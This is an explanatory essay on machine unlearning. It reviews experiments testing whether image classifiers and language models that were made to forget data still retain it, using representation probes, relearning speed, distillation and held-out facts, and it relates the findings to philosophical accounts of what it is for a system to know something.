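A second measure in *RULER* needs no retrained network. For each forgotten record, it finds the retained record with the most similar representation, then ranks that similarity against the same measurement for retained records. A rank of 0.5 means that the forgotten record's similarity is typical of retained records. *RULER* applied this measure to a network that classified faces as male or female, with all photographs of certain people as the forget set. When the forget set held 1% of the photographs, the rank was 0.94 before unlearning. Across three sizes of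 forget set, gradient ascent and fine-tuning left ranks between 0.70 and 0.91.

The paper interprets these ranks as a sign that the network had memorised identities it was not trained to recognise. That may be right, but every photograph of the forgotten person is in the forget set, so the nearest retained photograph must show someone else. A high rank could just mean that these faces look typical to a gender classifier. On the tabular data, the ranks for retrained networks departed from 0.5 much as those for unlearned networks did, which suggests that the rank partly reflects the data. The measure that does use a retrained network was close to zero for the faces and varied widely.

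Unlearning can also leave its own trace in the hidden layers. On CIFAR-10 and two other image collections, a random 5% of photographs had ranks of about 0.5 in the original ResNet-18, so they did not stand out. After gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set, their ranks fell to between 0.03 and 0.16, which means the method had pushed the forgotten photographs unusually far from all the others. Someone with access to the hidden layers might be able to tell which photographs the developer had tried to remove, a privacy problem that the original network did not have.

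### Relearning from five photographs

*Erased, but Not Gone* also tested whether the differences inside its networks had practical consequences. It fine-tuned each network on five airplane photographs and counted the epochs until the network recognised 90% of airplanes in the test set.

| Network | Runs that reached 90% | Epochs needed | Accuracy on other classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
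| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

SSD and POUR-D recovered sooner than any retrained network and kept more of their accuracy on the other classes. This fits their probe scores, which were 25 points above the retrained network's. SCRUB also recovered quickly, but that doesn't show that it retained knowledge, because its accuracy on the other nine classes was 0% and it may have been labeling every image "airplane".

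Amnesiac's result is harder to explain. A probe on its last hidden layer recognised airplanes 75% of the time, more often than with SSD or POUR-D, yet the network never reached the threshold in three runs, while most retrained networks did. Evidently, a network can fail to relearn a class from five photographs even when a new last layer trained on thousands of labelled photographs can recognise it. Three runs per method under one set of training conditions are not enough to show how common such cases are. The networks that recovered faster also had membership rates well below the retrained network's, so their results do not show that a network with matching outputs would relearn faster than a retrained one.

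## How models with matching outputs respond to further training

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* reports a more direct test than the relearning from five airplane photographs, where the outputs had not matched. Its researchers trained an original model to copy a retrained model's outputs, and the two models' outputs became almost the same. The copy still relearned the forgotten material much faster than the retrained model did.

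### Copying a retrained model's outputs

The first experiment used language models with about 100 million parameters. The original model trained on 2 billion tokens, half English and half Korean, and the Korean half was the forget set. The retrained model had the same design but trained only on the billion English tokens.

The retrained model then served as the teacher for two students. One student, called the converted model here, started from the original model's weights. The other, the fresh model, started from random weights. Both read equal amounts of English and Korean text, and each training step reduced the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities for the next token, $p_r$, and the student's, $p_s$:

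$$\mathrm{KL}(p_r\,\|\,p_s)=\sum_v p_r(v)\ln\frac{p_r(v)}{p_s(v)}$$

The sum runs over every possible next token $v$. If the teacher gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the student gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.02. On Korean text, the students were learning to predict as badly as a model never trained on Korean, and their divergence from the teacher fell towards zero.

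The researchers then fine-tuned the retrained model and both students on Korean for 500 steps, using about 8 million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean text in the original model's training data. Every five steps, they measured each model's loss on Korean text kept aside for testing. Because the speed of learning depends on the step size, they tried ten step sizes from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$ and compared the best result for each model.

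The converted model quickly relearned Korean. The retrained model and the fresh model learned it much more slowly, at similar speeds. The same pattern appeared at every step size.

A second experiment produced the same result with 300-million-parameter models and arithmetic. The models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Their training data mixed English text with equations, such as "36 / 9 = 4", and word problems. The retrained model's data had more English text in place of the multiplication and division.

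### What the controls rule out

Any model that has learned English may pick up some Korean in 500 steps. The retrained model is the baseline for this, so only the converted model's lead over it could be evidence of retention.

The fresh model is a control for the effect of copying the teacher. Unlike the retrained model, both the fresh and converted models were trained to match the teacher's outputs on Korean text, which might have prepared them to learn the language. But the fresh model relearned Korean about as slowly as the retrained model, so the converted model's advantage must come from the weights it started with.

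A defender of the second premise can object that the outputs were not identical, since the divergence approached zero without reaching it. A small average divergence can hide differences on unlikely tokens. Suppose the teacher gives the correct Korean token a probability of 0.0001 and the student gives it 0.0002, with the other tokens reduced in proportion. The student is twice as likely to produce the correct token, but the divergence is only about 0.00003. The fresh model's copy was also imperfect, so small errors do not generally make relearning fast. But the converted model's errors might be systematic traces of Korean, while the fresh model's might be noise.

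The agreement also covers only the kinds of text used for copying. The experiment therefore doesn't refute the second premise for models with identical outputs on every input, though the network with the unused airplane unit does. The experiment is still strong evidence against the premise for the kind of match a developer could realistically obtain and measure.

The controls don't show whether the converted model's weights had kept Korean vocabulary and grammar or only features that help with learning any second language. The converted model had also trained for longer in total, because it went through the original training and then the copying. In the language experiment, the original model was trained on twice as much text as the retrained one. The two were more closely matched in the arithmetic experiment, where both trained for 1,000 steps on about 100 million tokens before copying began.

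To separate these explanations, researchers could train another original model on English and Finnish, convert it in the same way, and then teach it Korean. If it learned Korean just as fast, the head start would come from general features or extra training. Retained knowledge of Korean is the more likely explanation, but the published controls do not establish it.

### Damaging the weights before copying

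The fresh model's slow relearning suggests copying the wanted behaviour into weights that never contained the unwanted knowledge. The behaviour can be copied from an unlearned model, so the developer doesn't need a retrained one. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* tested this with three unlearning methods. One of them, MaxEnt, trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when given material it is meant to forget. On the arithmetic task, MaxEnt cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to about 1%, and accuracy on addition and subtraction from 88% to 80%.

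New student models trained to copy the unlearned models relearned much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a retrained model. This slowed relearning less for arithmetic with RMU, a method that pushes the representations of forgotten material in a random direction. RMU had already reduced accuracy on addition and subtraction to 62%, so its students learned from a worse teacher.

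Training a fresh student takes about as many steps as retraining. To reduce the cost, the researchers developed UNDO, which only partly randomises the unlearned model's weights before copying:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ controls how much of each old weight is lost, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, a weight of 0.5 with a noise value of 0.3 becomes $0.4\times0.5+0.06\times0.3=0.218$. The damaged model then learns to copy the unlearned model until it regains at least 95% of its performance on the retained material or has gone through the training data once.

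More damage slowed relearning but lengthened the repair. With $\alpha=0.6$, the repair took about 35% of the original training data for the language models and 20% for the arithmetic models. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a retrained model and used 60–80% of the computation that retraining takes. The developer needed to label only 0.01% of the training data as wanted or unwanted, whereas filtering before retraining requires checking all of it.

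UNDO's effect on a large model's general ability is less certain. The researchers applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model originally trained on 2 trillion tokens, but repaired it with only 300 million. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 55% to 49% with $\alpha=0.25$ and to 25%, the level of guessing, with $\alpha=0.6$. The milder setting slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, but other methods offered a similar trade-off between safety and general ability. The researchers think more repair would help, which a company with the full training data could test.

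### How one training step can end the agreement

A small example shows how much two networks with matching outputs can differ after the single last-layer step that Dolgova and colleagues analysed. Suppose one network has a hidden value of $x$ and a last weight of 2, while another has a hidden value of $2x$ and a last weight of 1, so both output $2x$.

Now give both networks one training step on $x=1$ with a target of 3. Both currently output 2. If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient with respect to the output is $2-3=-1$. The last weight changes by the step size times the hidden value, with the sign reversed because the gradient is −1. With a step size of 0.1, the results are:

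| Network | Hidden value | New last weight | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Second | 2 | 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.2 | 2.4 |

In general, a step on input $x_i$ changes the output for input $x_j$ by $-\eta\,g_i\,\phi(x_i)^\top\phi(x_j)$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $g_i$ the gradient with respect to the output. Networks with the same outputs have the same $g_i$, so any difference in the change comes from the inner product of the two representations. Adding up the squared differences over all pairs of inputs gives

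$$\sum_i\frac{\|F_i^{r}-F_i^{u}\|^2}{\eta^2\|g_i\|^2}=\big\|\Phi_r\Phi_r^\top-\Phi_u\Phi_u^\top\big\|^2$$

where $F_i$ contains a network's outputs on all the inputs after a step on $x_i$, and each row of $\Phi$ is the representation of one input. The letters $r$ and $u$ mark the retrained and unlearned networks. In the example, the inner products are 1 and 4, so the right-hand side is $3^2=9$. The left-hand side is $0.3^2/0.1^2$, which is also 9.

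The outputs keep agreeing after every such step only if all the inner products are equal, which means one representation is a rotation or reflection of the other. Two networks retrained from different seeds would rarely meet this condition. In the example, the gap comes from scale alone and is not evidence of retained knowledge, since anyone who can read $2x$ can calculate $x$.

Choosing the step size separately for each network can remove a gap of this kind. With a step size of 0.4, the first network's weight and output also rise to 2.4. The Korean experiment included a search over ten step sizes, so a simple difference in scale is unlikely to explain the converted model's lead. The search doesn't rule out more complicated differences, such as one representation being stretched in only some directions.

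### Features that retraining gains

Removing data can also cause a retrained network to learn something that the original never learned. Dolgova and colleagues prove this for a small network and artificial data with two clues to the right answer. The first clue, a shortcut, works for every example. The second, which depends on whether two inputs have the same sign, points to the right answer in the retain set and the wrong one in the forget set. The inputs are scaled so that these effects cancel, so a network trained on all the data relies on the shortcut and never learns to use the second clue.

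Without the forget set, nothing cancels the second clue, so the retrained network learns it. Over time, the shortcut becomes negligible by comparison. This happens even if the forget set is an arbitrarily small share of the data.

Unlearning methods may not reproduce this change. If the forget set is a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data, random labelling leaves the shortcut $(1-\varepsilon)/2\varepsilon$ times as strong as the second clue. For a forget set of 1%, this ratio is 49.5, whereas after retraining it approaches zero. Gradient ascent reaches the retrained network's balance, but it can take almost as long as retraining.

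Dolgova and colleagues then tested eight unlearning methods on CIFAR-100. They removed one class from each of its 20 families of related classes, a fifth of the training data in total. They used small vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet and ran each method with 20 random seeds. They compared the networks by their features, which they defined as patterns of response to the photographs that recurred across networks. The retrained networks had lost some of the original networks' features and gained others, in roughly equal measure.

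They also froze each network's hidden layers and trained a new last layer to recognise 102 kinds of flower. The last column gives the accuracy on that task:

| Network | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy, all classes | Flower accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 100.0% | 0.0% | 70.8% | 90.3% |
| Influence Unlearning | 100.0% | 100.0% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| Representation Unlearning | 100.0% | 2.8% | 70.6% | 85.6% |
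| NegGrad+ | 97.2% | 0.0% | 67.4% | 84.4% |
| SalUn | 94.9% | 0.9% | 66.3% | 80.4% |
| Random labels | 93.3% | 0.4% | 65.1% | 75.5% |

Influence Unlearning barely changed the network. Among the methods that did make the network forget the classes, those that produced networks with fewer of the retrained networks' features on flower photographs generally produced networks that were worse at recognising flowers. These networks' representations had lost useful information that retraining would have kept.

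In a relearning test, the researchers trained a new last layer on the retain set and half of the forget set, then measured accuracy on the whole forget set. Networks whose features differed more from those of the retrained networks generally also differed more in accuracy, with some scoring higher and others lower. Representation Unlearning came closest to retraining on the three standard accuracy scores, but its features differed most on the forgotten photographs, and its accuracy gap after relearning was among the largest.

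To test whether the features caused these gaps, Dolgova and colleagues added missing features to SalUn's networks and removed surplus ones. The more features they corrected, the closer the networks came to retrained ones, both on flowers and in the relearning test. Adding random features did not produce the same improvement on flowers. In the relearning test, removing the surplus features and adding random ones helped, but less than adding the missing ones.

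In these experiments, the unlearned networks matched the retrained ones only roughly, and only in accuracy. Pretraining on ImageNet had given even the retrained networks features for many kinds of object, but similar patterns appeared in ResNet-56 networks trained only on CIFAR-100. The experiments show that an unlearned network can diverge from a retrained one because it lacks features, not only because it has kept too many. A relearning test is therefore evidence that knowledge remains only if the unlearned network does better than the retrained one.

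### Recovery without the forgotten photographs

If an attacker trains a network on forgotten material, some of the improvement will be new learning. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, in *From Dormant to Deleted*, avoided this problem by fine-tuning unlearned image classifiers on the retain set alone. Their main forget set contained 500 unusual airplane photographs from CIFAR-10, a tenth of the airplane class. A network retrained without these photographs recognised about half of them.

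Several unlearning methods, including SCRUB and random labelling, reduced accuracy on these photographs to about the same level. After ten more epochs on the retain set, their networks' accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The retrained network received the same extra training and stayed at about 50%.

The recovery is strong evidence that the unlearned networks still contained information specific to the forgotten photographs. The extra training included none of those photographs, so it could not have directly supplied the missing labels. General features are also a poor explanation, because the retain set alone should then have been enough for the retrained network to improve. A greater tendency to output "airplane" would not explain why the same recovery occurred when the forget set contained unusual photographs from all ten classes.

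The choice of unusual photographs was essential, because retrained networks recognised almost all typical airplanes anyway.

The methods most vulnerable to recovery had moved the weights only a short distance from the original model's, and further training on the same data could apparently undo the change. Recovery was somewhat weaker when the researchers used test photographs instead of the retain set, especially with few or no forgotten examples added. Networks resisted recovery much better if the researchers first added random noise to every weight and then repaired the damage using the retain set, much as UNDO does, but these networks lost some accuracy on ordinary test photographs.

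Siddiqui and colleagues had a properly retrained control, but before relearning the networks matched only in accuracy, so an auditor who compared their probabilities might have told them apart.

### Language models without a retrained model

Most relearning experiments on large language models have no retrained model for comparison. In an early example, *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored what two unlearning methods had suppressed. Unrelated data is very unlikely to have taught the models the forgotten material, so this result is stronger evidence that the knowledge remained than fast relearning from the forget set would be.

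Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, objected that relearning time has no reliable baseline. If a model recovers in 100 steps, nobody can say whether that is fast without knowing how long an ignorant model would take. Their alternative has four steps:

1. Collect facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
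2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Fine-tune the model on four-fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

One way to test whether unlearning has removed knowledge is to fine-tune the model on some of the facts it was meant to forget, then ask it about the rest. If it answers correctly, it cannot have learned the answers from the fine-tuning facts, so they must have remained in its weights. Deeb and Roger applied this test to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with 628 facts for fine-tuning and 157 for testing. On facts learned in initial training, the unlearned model's accuracy was at least 88% of the original model's after the same fine-tuning, for all three unlearning methods.

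The questions were multiple-choice, so guessing alone gives a recovery rate well above zero. If the original model is right 80% of the time and a guesser 25%, the guesser's recovery rate is 31%, which is still far below 88%.

Deeb and Roger also tested whether the facts were independent, using invented people with random birthdays. After fine-tuning on some of the birthdays, a model that had never learned any of them answered at most 31.2% of questions about the rest correctly, not far above guessing. They then taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and applied unlearning methods. Two methods had recovery rates below 35%, which may be close to the result for a model that never learned the birthdays, if the original model answered nearly all the questions correctly. Facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning may therefore be easier to remove than facts learned in initial training.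 This is a reason for caution about TOFU, whose invented authors are also taught by fine-tuning.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, studied what happens after repeated deletion requests. They used Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter language model, with scientific abstracts and computer code as the data. The original model's accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. After 100 requests, each handled with gradient ascent, they fine-tuned the model on everything it was supposed to have forgotten:

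| Step size in unlearning | Forget accuracy, before → after relearning | Retain accuracy, before → after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% → 80.8% | 14.4% → 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 1.8% |

With the two smaller steps, the model had seemed ruined, but brief training on the forget set also restored its performance on the retain set. That training could hardly have taught so much unrelated material, so the model must have kept most of it. Accuracy on the forget set is weaker evidence of retained knowledge, because the model was training on that data. This accuracy ended up higher than the original model's. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning had reinforced useful features, but a simpler possibility is that the extra training taught the model more about the forget set.

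With the largest step, neither kind of performance returned. This slow relearning reflects general damage, not successful removal of the chosen data.

One combination of methods came closer to lasting removal. It lowered forget accuracy from 78.9% to 27.8%, and training on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. But accuracy on the retain set also fell by 14 percentage points and recovered only two of them. The attack was also weaker than the one in Xu and colleagues' main experiments, where a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance, because it included none of the forgotten data.

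*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies syntax, the form of sentences, as a hidden cause of models recovering forgotten answers after fine-tuning on harmless text. This could explain why only some texts have this effect. But if the harmless text doesn't contain the answers, they must still come from the model.

### Relearning speed as a measure

The most convincing relearning tests check for information that the extra training cannot supply. Generally useful features can help a model learn Korean faster from Korean text, but the model can't use them to work out the random birthday of an invented person. Recovery of facts that were absent from the relearning data is therefore better evidence of retention than fast progress on the forget set.

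Where the relearning data do include forgotten material, the unlearned model must be compared with a retrained model given the same training, using the best step size for each. The models' performance on other tasks matters too, as SCRUB's apparent recovery of airplanes showed. A recovery figure is hard to interpret on its own. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), the best method had a forget knowledge rate (a score for remaining forgotten knowledge) of 11% after further training on the retain set, against 18% for its predecessor. These figures rank the two methods, but determining whether 11% is more than chance requires the score of a model that never learned the material.

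Slow relearning is weaker evidence that knowledge was removed than fast relearning is that it was retained. A developer can train a model to relearn slowly, as *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* does by repeatedly mixing the model's weights with random ones. This mixing may destroy the stored information, but other methods may only make the model harder for an attacker to train. Deeb and Roger tested a model protected by RepNoise, which adds noise to harmful representations to resist fine-tuning. When they tried a wide range of step sizes and training lengths, the model recovered as much accuracy as the original model reached with fine-tuning. The biology models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data are a stronger case, because they resisted long fine-tuning and had never learned the material.

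No experiment yet has combined closely matched outputs with relearning data that excludes the forgotten material. The Korean experiment matched outputs closely, but its relearning data contained the forgotten language. Siddiqui and colleagues restored forgotten answers without showing the network any forgotten photographs, but they had matched only accuracy beforehand. In a stricter test, researchers would teach a model unguessable facts, train it to copy the outputs of a model that never learned them, and then fine-tune both models on half of the facts. If only the first model could then answer questions about the other half, it would have kept those facts even while its outputs nearly matched the second model's.

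## Whether knowing is a matter of outputs, dispositions or stored states

Before its extra training, the converted model in the Korean experiment predicted Korean text about as badly as a model that had never trained on it. Whether it still knew any Korean then depends on what knowing is. The second premise is that networks that behave alike know the same things. If knowing is only a matter of outputs, this premise is true by definition. If knowing is a disposition, whether the premise is true depends on which conditions count. If knowing requires an inner state, the premise can be false even for networks with identical outputs.

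### Knowing as what a system does

People credit one another with knowledge without examining anyone's brain. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who thought a robot that behaved like a speaker of a language would have as good a claim as a human to know how that language works, however different its mechanism. Block opposes behaviourism but thinks Dummett is partly right. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy. Psychologists then discover that one species reasons directly with English sentences, while the other first translates them into an artificial language. Block says it would be crude chauvinism to conclude from this that the Martians are not intelligent.

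Neural networks seem to suit this view, since no single weight stores a fact. ICLR Blogposts' *A Philosophy of Model Editing* holds that a network knows something because its calculations consistently produce it: "A fact is not stored; it is enacted". *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) similarly argues that whether a network has concepts depends on what it does and why, not on how it stores them. On this view, the unused airplane unit adds nothing to what a network knows, because deleting it wouldn't change any of its answers.

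A system receives only some of the inputs it could receive. If knowing depended only on the outputs a system had actually produced, a model that nobody had asked about the capital of Peru would not yet know it, and two networks with the same record so far would know the same things even if their next answers differed. Block finds the same weakness in the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A machine could pass by luck or fail for some irrelevant reason. He therefore considers a better definition, on which conversational intelligence is a disposition to reply sensibly to any series of messages, including those that nobody sends.

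### Knowing as a disposition

The best-known defence of this idea is Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds in Ryle's work a view it calls analytical behaviourism, on which saying that someone believes something means saying what that person might do in particular situations, not describing an internal state. Block reports that Ryle drew a comparison with brittleness, which is just the fact that something breaks easily. A glass is brittle even if nothing ever strikes it, just as a doctor still knows how to treat asthma while asleep.

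Aslam and colleagues' definition is partly dispositional, since it depends on what a system can do under appropriate conditions. But they also require the system to have encoded what it knows, which Ryle would not.

Block also distinguishes dispositions from capacities. A disposition is roughly a list of rules of the form "if this input arrives, that output follows". The rules for a capacity also include the system's internal state. For example, a machine that could reason well but believed that doing so was against its interests would have the capacity to give intelligent answers but not the disposition. A language model trained to refuse certain questions may be in a similar position.

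Two networks with identical outputs on every input have the same dispositions to answer as long as their weights stay fixed. They can still differ in how they respond to training, as the relearning experiments showed. Anyone defending a dispositional account therefore has to specify whether training is one of the "appropriate conditions".

### Knowing as an inner state

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued against behaviourism that a mental state can exist without any of its usual behaviour. *Some objections to behaviorism* (Speaks, 2006) quotes his example of "super-spartans", who feel pain and dislike it but have learned never to wince or scream. They still calmly admit to being in pain, so Putnam also imagines "super-super-spartans", who pretend not even to know the word. If this story makes sense, being in pain does not guarantee any particular behaviour.

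The same objection applies to tests of unlearning. An auditor who finds that a model behaves as if it were ignorant infers that it is ignorant, but a perfect actor could behave the same way without being ignorant. Pain is a feeling and knowledge is not, but the example is easy to adapt. If a spy trains herself to answer every question about a code as an ignorant person would, she still knows the code.

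*Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms* replies that behaviourists need only claim that a difference in mental state makes some discoverable difference to how a person is disposed to behave. For example, the spy would use the code if her orders changed. This reply protects the dispositional account by counting behaviour under more conditions, and the converted model's fast relearning could count as a difference in disposition.

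Block's own example is a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. At each turn it finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and gives its next line. It would talk as well as a person, but Block holds that it has no intelligence at all and concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent must depend on the processing behind it. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.

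Putnam's example matters more for unlearning than Block's, because auditors worry that a model is hiding knowledge rather than faking it. Block's machine is also a less convincing example for knowledge than for intelligence, since a table of correct answers at least contains the facts.

There is also a practical reason to examine a model's internal states. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that researchers can read and alter every internal value of a language model, which they cannot do with a person. But a model's behaviour gives them less evidence of belief than a person's does. An economist can find out what people really believe by offering them bets, but this doesn't work with a model because it can't collect winnings.

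### Memories that people cannot retrieve

Psychologists face a similar problem when someone fails to recall a word. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) gave people one chance to learn lists of 12, 24 or 48 words from named categories, then tested recall with and without the category names as cues. People recalled more words with cues, and the advantage was larger for longer lists and for lists with fewer words per category. Tulving and Pearlstone concluded that many of the missing words were available in memory but not accessible without a cue.

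The same distinction applies to a language model that fails to answer one wording of a question but answers another. Changing the prompt doesn't change the weights, so the answer must come from the model or from the prompt. Both cases need a control, because a person who never saw the list might still guess "carrot" from the cue "vegetable". For the language model, the control is a retrained model given the same prompts.

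The comparison fails if two networks give identical outputs on every input, because no prompt can get an answer from one but not the other. Researchers must instead use a probe or fine-tuning. Unlike a cue, a probe adds a newly trained classifier, and fine-tuning changes the memory it is meant to test.

A closer parallel to the relearning experiments is a method developed by the nineteenth-century German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus. He learned lists of nonsense syllables until he could recite them, let time pass, and then measured how long he took to learn them again. If $T_1$ is the original learning time and $T_2$ the relearning time, the savings are

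$$\frac{T_1-T_2}{T_1}$$

If a list takes 20 minutes to learn and 12 minutes to relearn, the savings are 40%. Savings can show that something remains in memory even when a person can't recall a single syllable.

Ebbinghaus could use his own first attempt at a list as the baseline because he already knew how to learn a list. The first attempt of a network that started from random weights would be a misleading baseline, so researchers need a retrained model instead. Ebbinghaus had no equivalent of that model, but general knowledge was little help with his nonsense syllables, which makes them more like Deeb and Roger's random birthdays than like Korean text.

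### Information that a network does not use

If knowing requires an inner state, information that a probe can read may not be enough. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that a pattern of hidden values represents a property of the input if it meets three criteria:

- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
- Use: the network uses that information to perform its task.
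- Misrepresentation: the pattern can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

She offers these as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

Harding would test whether a network uses information about a property by changing the hidden values so that every plausible probe becomes less certain about the property, leaving other information alone, and checking whether performance falls. Suppose a language model prefers "waves" to "wave" in "The man with the children ___ at us". If it relies on information that the subject is singular, removing that information should make the two words about equally likely.

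The unused airplane unit passes the information test but fails the use test, because changing its value affects neither score. It also cannot misrepresent anything, because nothing later in the network depends on it. By Harding's criteria, the network has information about airplanes but does not represent them for the task of sorting photographs.

A careless test could wrongly suggest that the network uses the airplane score. In the version that mixed the values to hide the unit, the airplane photograph's values were (9, 1, 7). Setting only the last value to 0 raises the bird score from 3 to 17 and lowers the ship score from 0 to −7. This happens because the airplane score, 7, is also part of the first value, and the two copies no longer cancel. Removing both copies gives (2, 1, 0), and the bird and ship scores return to 3 and 0.

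*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes the general point that a system can carry a lot of information about something without having any state that functions as a representation of it. The paper credits the philosopher Fred Dretske with distinguishing carrying information from representing.

Herrmann and Levinstein set a higher standard for states that resemble beliefs. Such a state should be accurate on questions the model can be expected to get right. It should also be coherent, so that a model that treats "Paris is in France" as true treats "Paris is not in France" as false. It should work the same way across subjects and help determine what the model writes. A state can meet each requirement more or less fully.

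These requirements also guard against misleading probes. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that seemed to detect whether a language model took a statement to be true. The probes were more than 80% accurate on common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the researchers added sentences containing "not". A probe that appears to find a forgotten fact in an unlearned model might likewise be detecting a feature of the wording.

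On both accounts, information that a probe can read but the network does not use does not count as knowledge. However, *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's criteria tie representation to a single task, when what a system represents should help explain its behaviour on many. The airplane unit is useless for telling birds from ships, but it would become useful if someone trained the network to recognise airplanes. Under Harding's criteria, whether the network represents airplanes would therefore depend on which task the researcher had in mind.

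### An unused unit, a lost key and a fast learner

Three cases show where the accounts of knowing disagree:

| Does the network know the forgotten material? | Outputs | Dispositions | Inner states |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unused unit holds the answer | No | Yes, if training counts | Only if unused information counts |
| The weights hold an encrypted copy, but the key is lost | No | Only if supplying the key counts | Only if unreadable information counts |
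| The network learns fast but never saw the material | No | Yes, if any training counts | No |

Suppose a developer encrypts deleted photographs, hides them in a network's weights, as Song and colleagues did with training data, and then destroys the key. Harding notes that individual messages are informative only relative to a way of decoding them. In the simplest unbreakable cipher, for example, for each bit of the photograph, a random key bit determines whether to flip it. The stored bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the original bit was, so without the key the stored bits carry no information about the photograph. For any other photograph of the same size, there is a key that would decode the stored bits into it.

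Most ciphers use a much shorter key, often 256 bits. Someone with unlimited computing power could try all $2^{256}$ keys (about $10^{77}$) and look for one that produces a recognisable photograph. The weights therefore contain information about the photograph in Shannon's sense, and they fail a standard based on mutual information. But nobody could extract that information in practice, and the network can do nothing with it, so it would be odd to call it knowledge.

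The fast learner poses the opposite problem. *UnUnlearning* (2024) imagines a model with simple concepts such as "ear", "tail", "big" and "striped", in which a cat is something with ears, eyes and a tail, and a tiger is a big, striped cat. A developer can remove "tiger" perfectly, but the model still has "cat", and it needs "big" and "striped" to recognise zebras. One sentence explaining what a tiger is could restore the concept. But a model that had never encountered tigers could learn about them just as easily. Saying that it knew about them all along would erase the difference between knowing something and being able to learn it.

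### Which conditions should count

It is too weak a standard to say that a network knows whatever it would say under some conditions. Enough fine-tuning can teach most networks most facts, so a network would count as knowing almost everything. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin raise a similar objection to the idea that a model can do whatever it reliably does under some set of conditions. If a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model gives the right answer without adding the numbers. They propose instead that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", a word they define for systems that may have no intentions.

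A defender of the second premise could respond by excluding training altogether. Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and weights, so a fine-tuned network is strictly a different model. The defender could then say that the converted model knew no Korean and only its fine-tuned successor did. But this makes it hard to explain how some models recovered facts that were absent from the extra training, since on this view their earlier weights held no knowledge of them.

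A better limit is to allow training but compare the result with retrained models that receive the same training. Let $u$ be the unlearned model, $r$ a retrained one, $T$ the extra training and $s$ the score on the forgotten material. The unlearned model's advantage is

$$\Delta_T=s\big(T(u)\big)-\mathbb{E}\big[s\big(T(r)\big)\big]$$

where the second term is the average over retrained models with different seeds. If the advantage is clearly larger than the normal variation among retrained models, the unlearned model started with something they lacked, whether the forgotten knowledge itself or only useful features. The comparison deals with the fast learner, because a retrained model of the same kind would learn just as fast.

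It also detects the unused unit. Suppose the engineer adds an "airplane" output to the retrained network and to the network with the unused unit, with all the new weights set to zero. The engineer then trains only these weights, for one step on the airplane photograph, with a target of 7, a step size of 0.01 and half the squared error as the loss. Each new weight becomes 0.07 times the corresponding hidden value. For the retrained network, whose hidden values are 2 and 1, the new weights are 0.14 and 0.07. The other network has these too, plus a weight of 0.49 from the unused unit. The airplane scores are now:

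| Photograph | Retrained network | Network with the unused unit |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.35 | 3.78 |
| Bird | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Ship | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The retrained network gives the bird a higher airplane score than it gives the airplane. A different step size would not change that order, because it would multiply all the scores by the same factor. The other network can already distinguish the airplane from the bird and the ship.

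Because of cases like the encrypted copy, the extra training must also be something a researcher could carry out, and the researcher must choose it without using the answers on which the networks will be tested. If someone installed the missing key and a decoding program in both networks, only the one with the encrypted copy would produce the photograph, so it would have an advantage. But nobody can do this if the key is lost. And someone who already had the photograph could construct a key that would decode the stored bits of any network, including the retrained one, into that photograph.

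Oddly, the network would then come to know the photograph if someone found the key, even though none of its weights had changed. Someone who thinks knowledge depends only on what is inside a system will reject this. But they would then have to say either that the network already knew the photograph when nobody could extract it, or that it still doesn't know the photograph now that anyone with the key can extract it.

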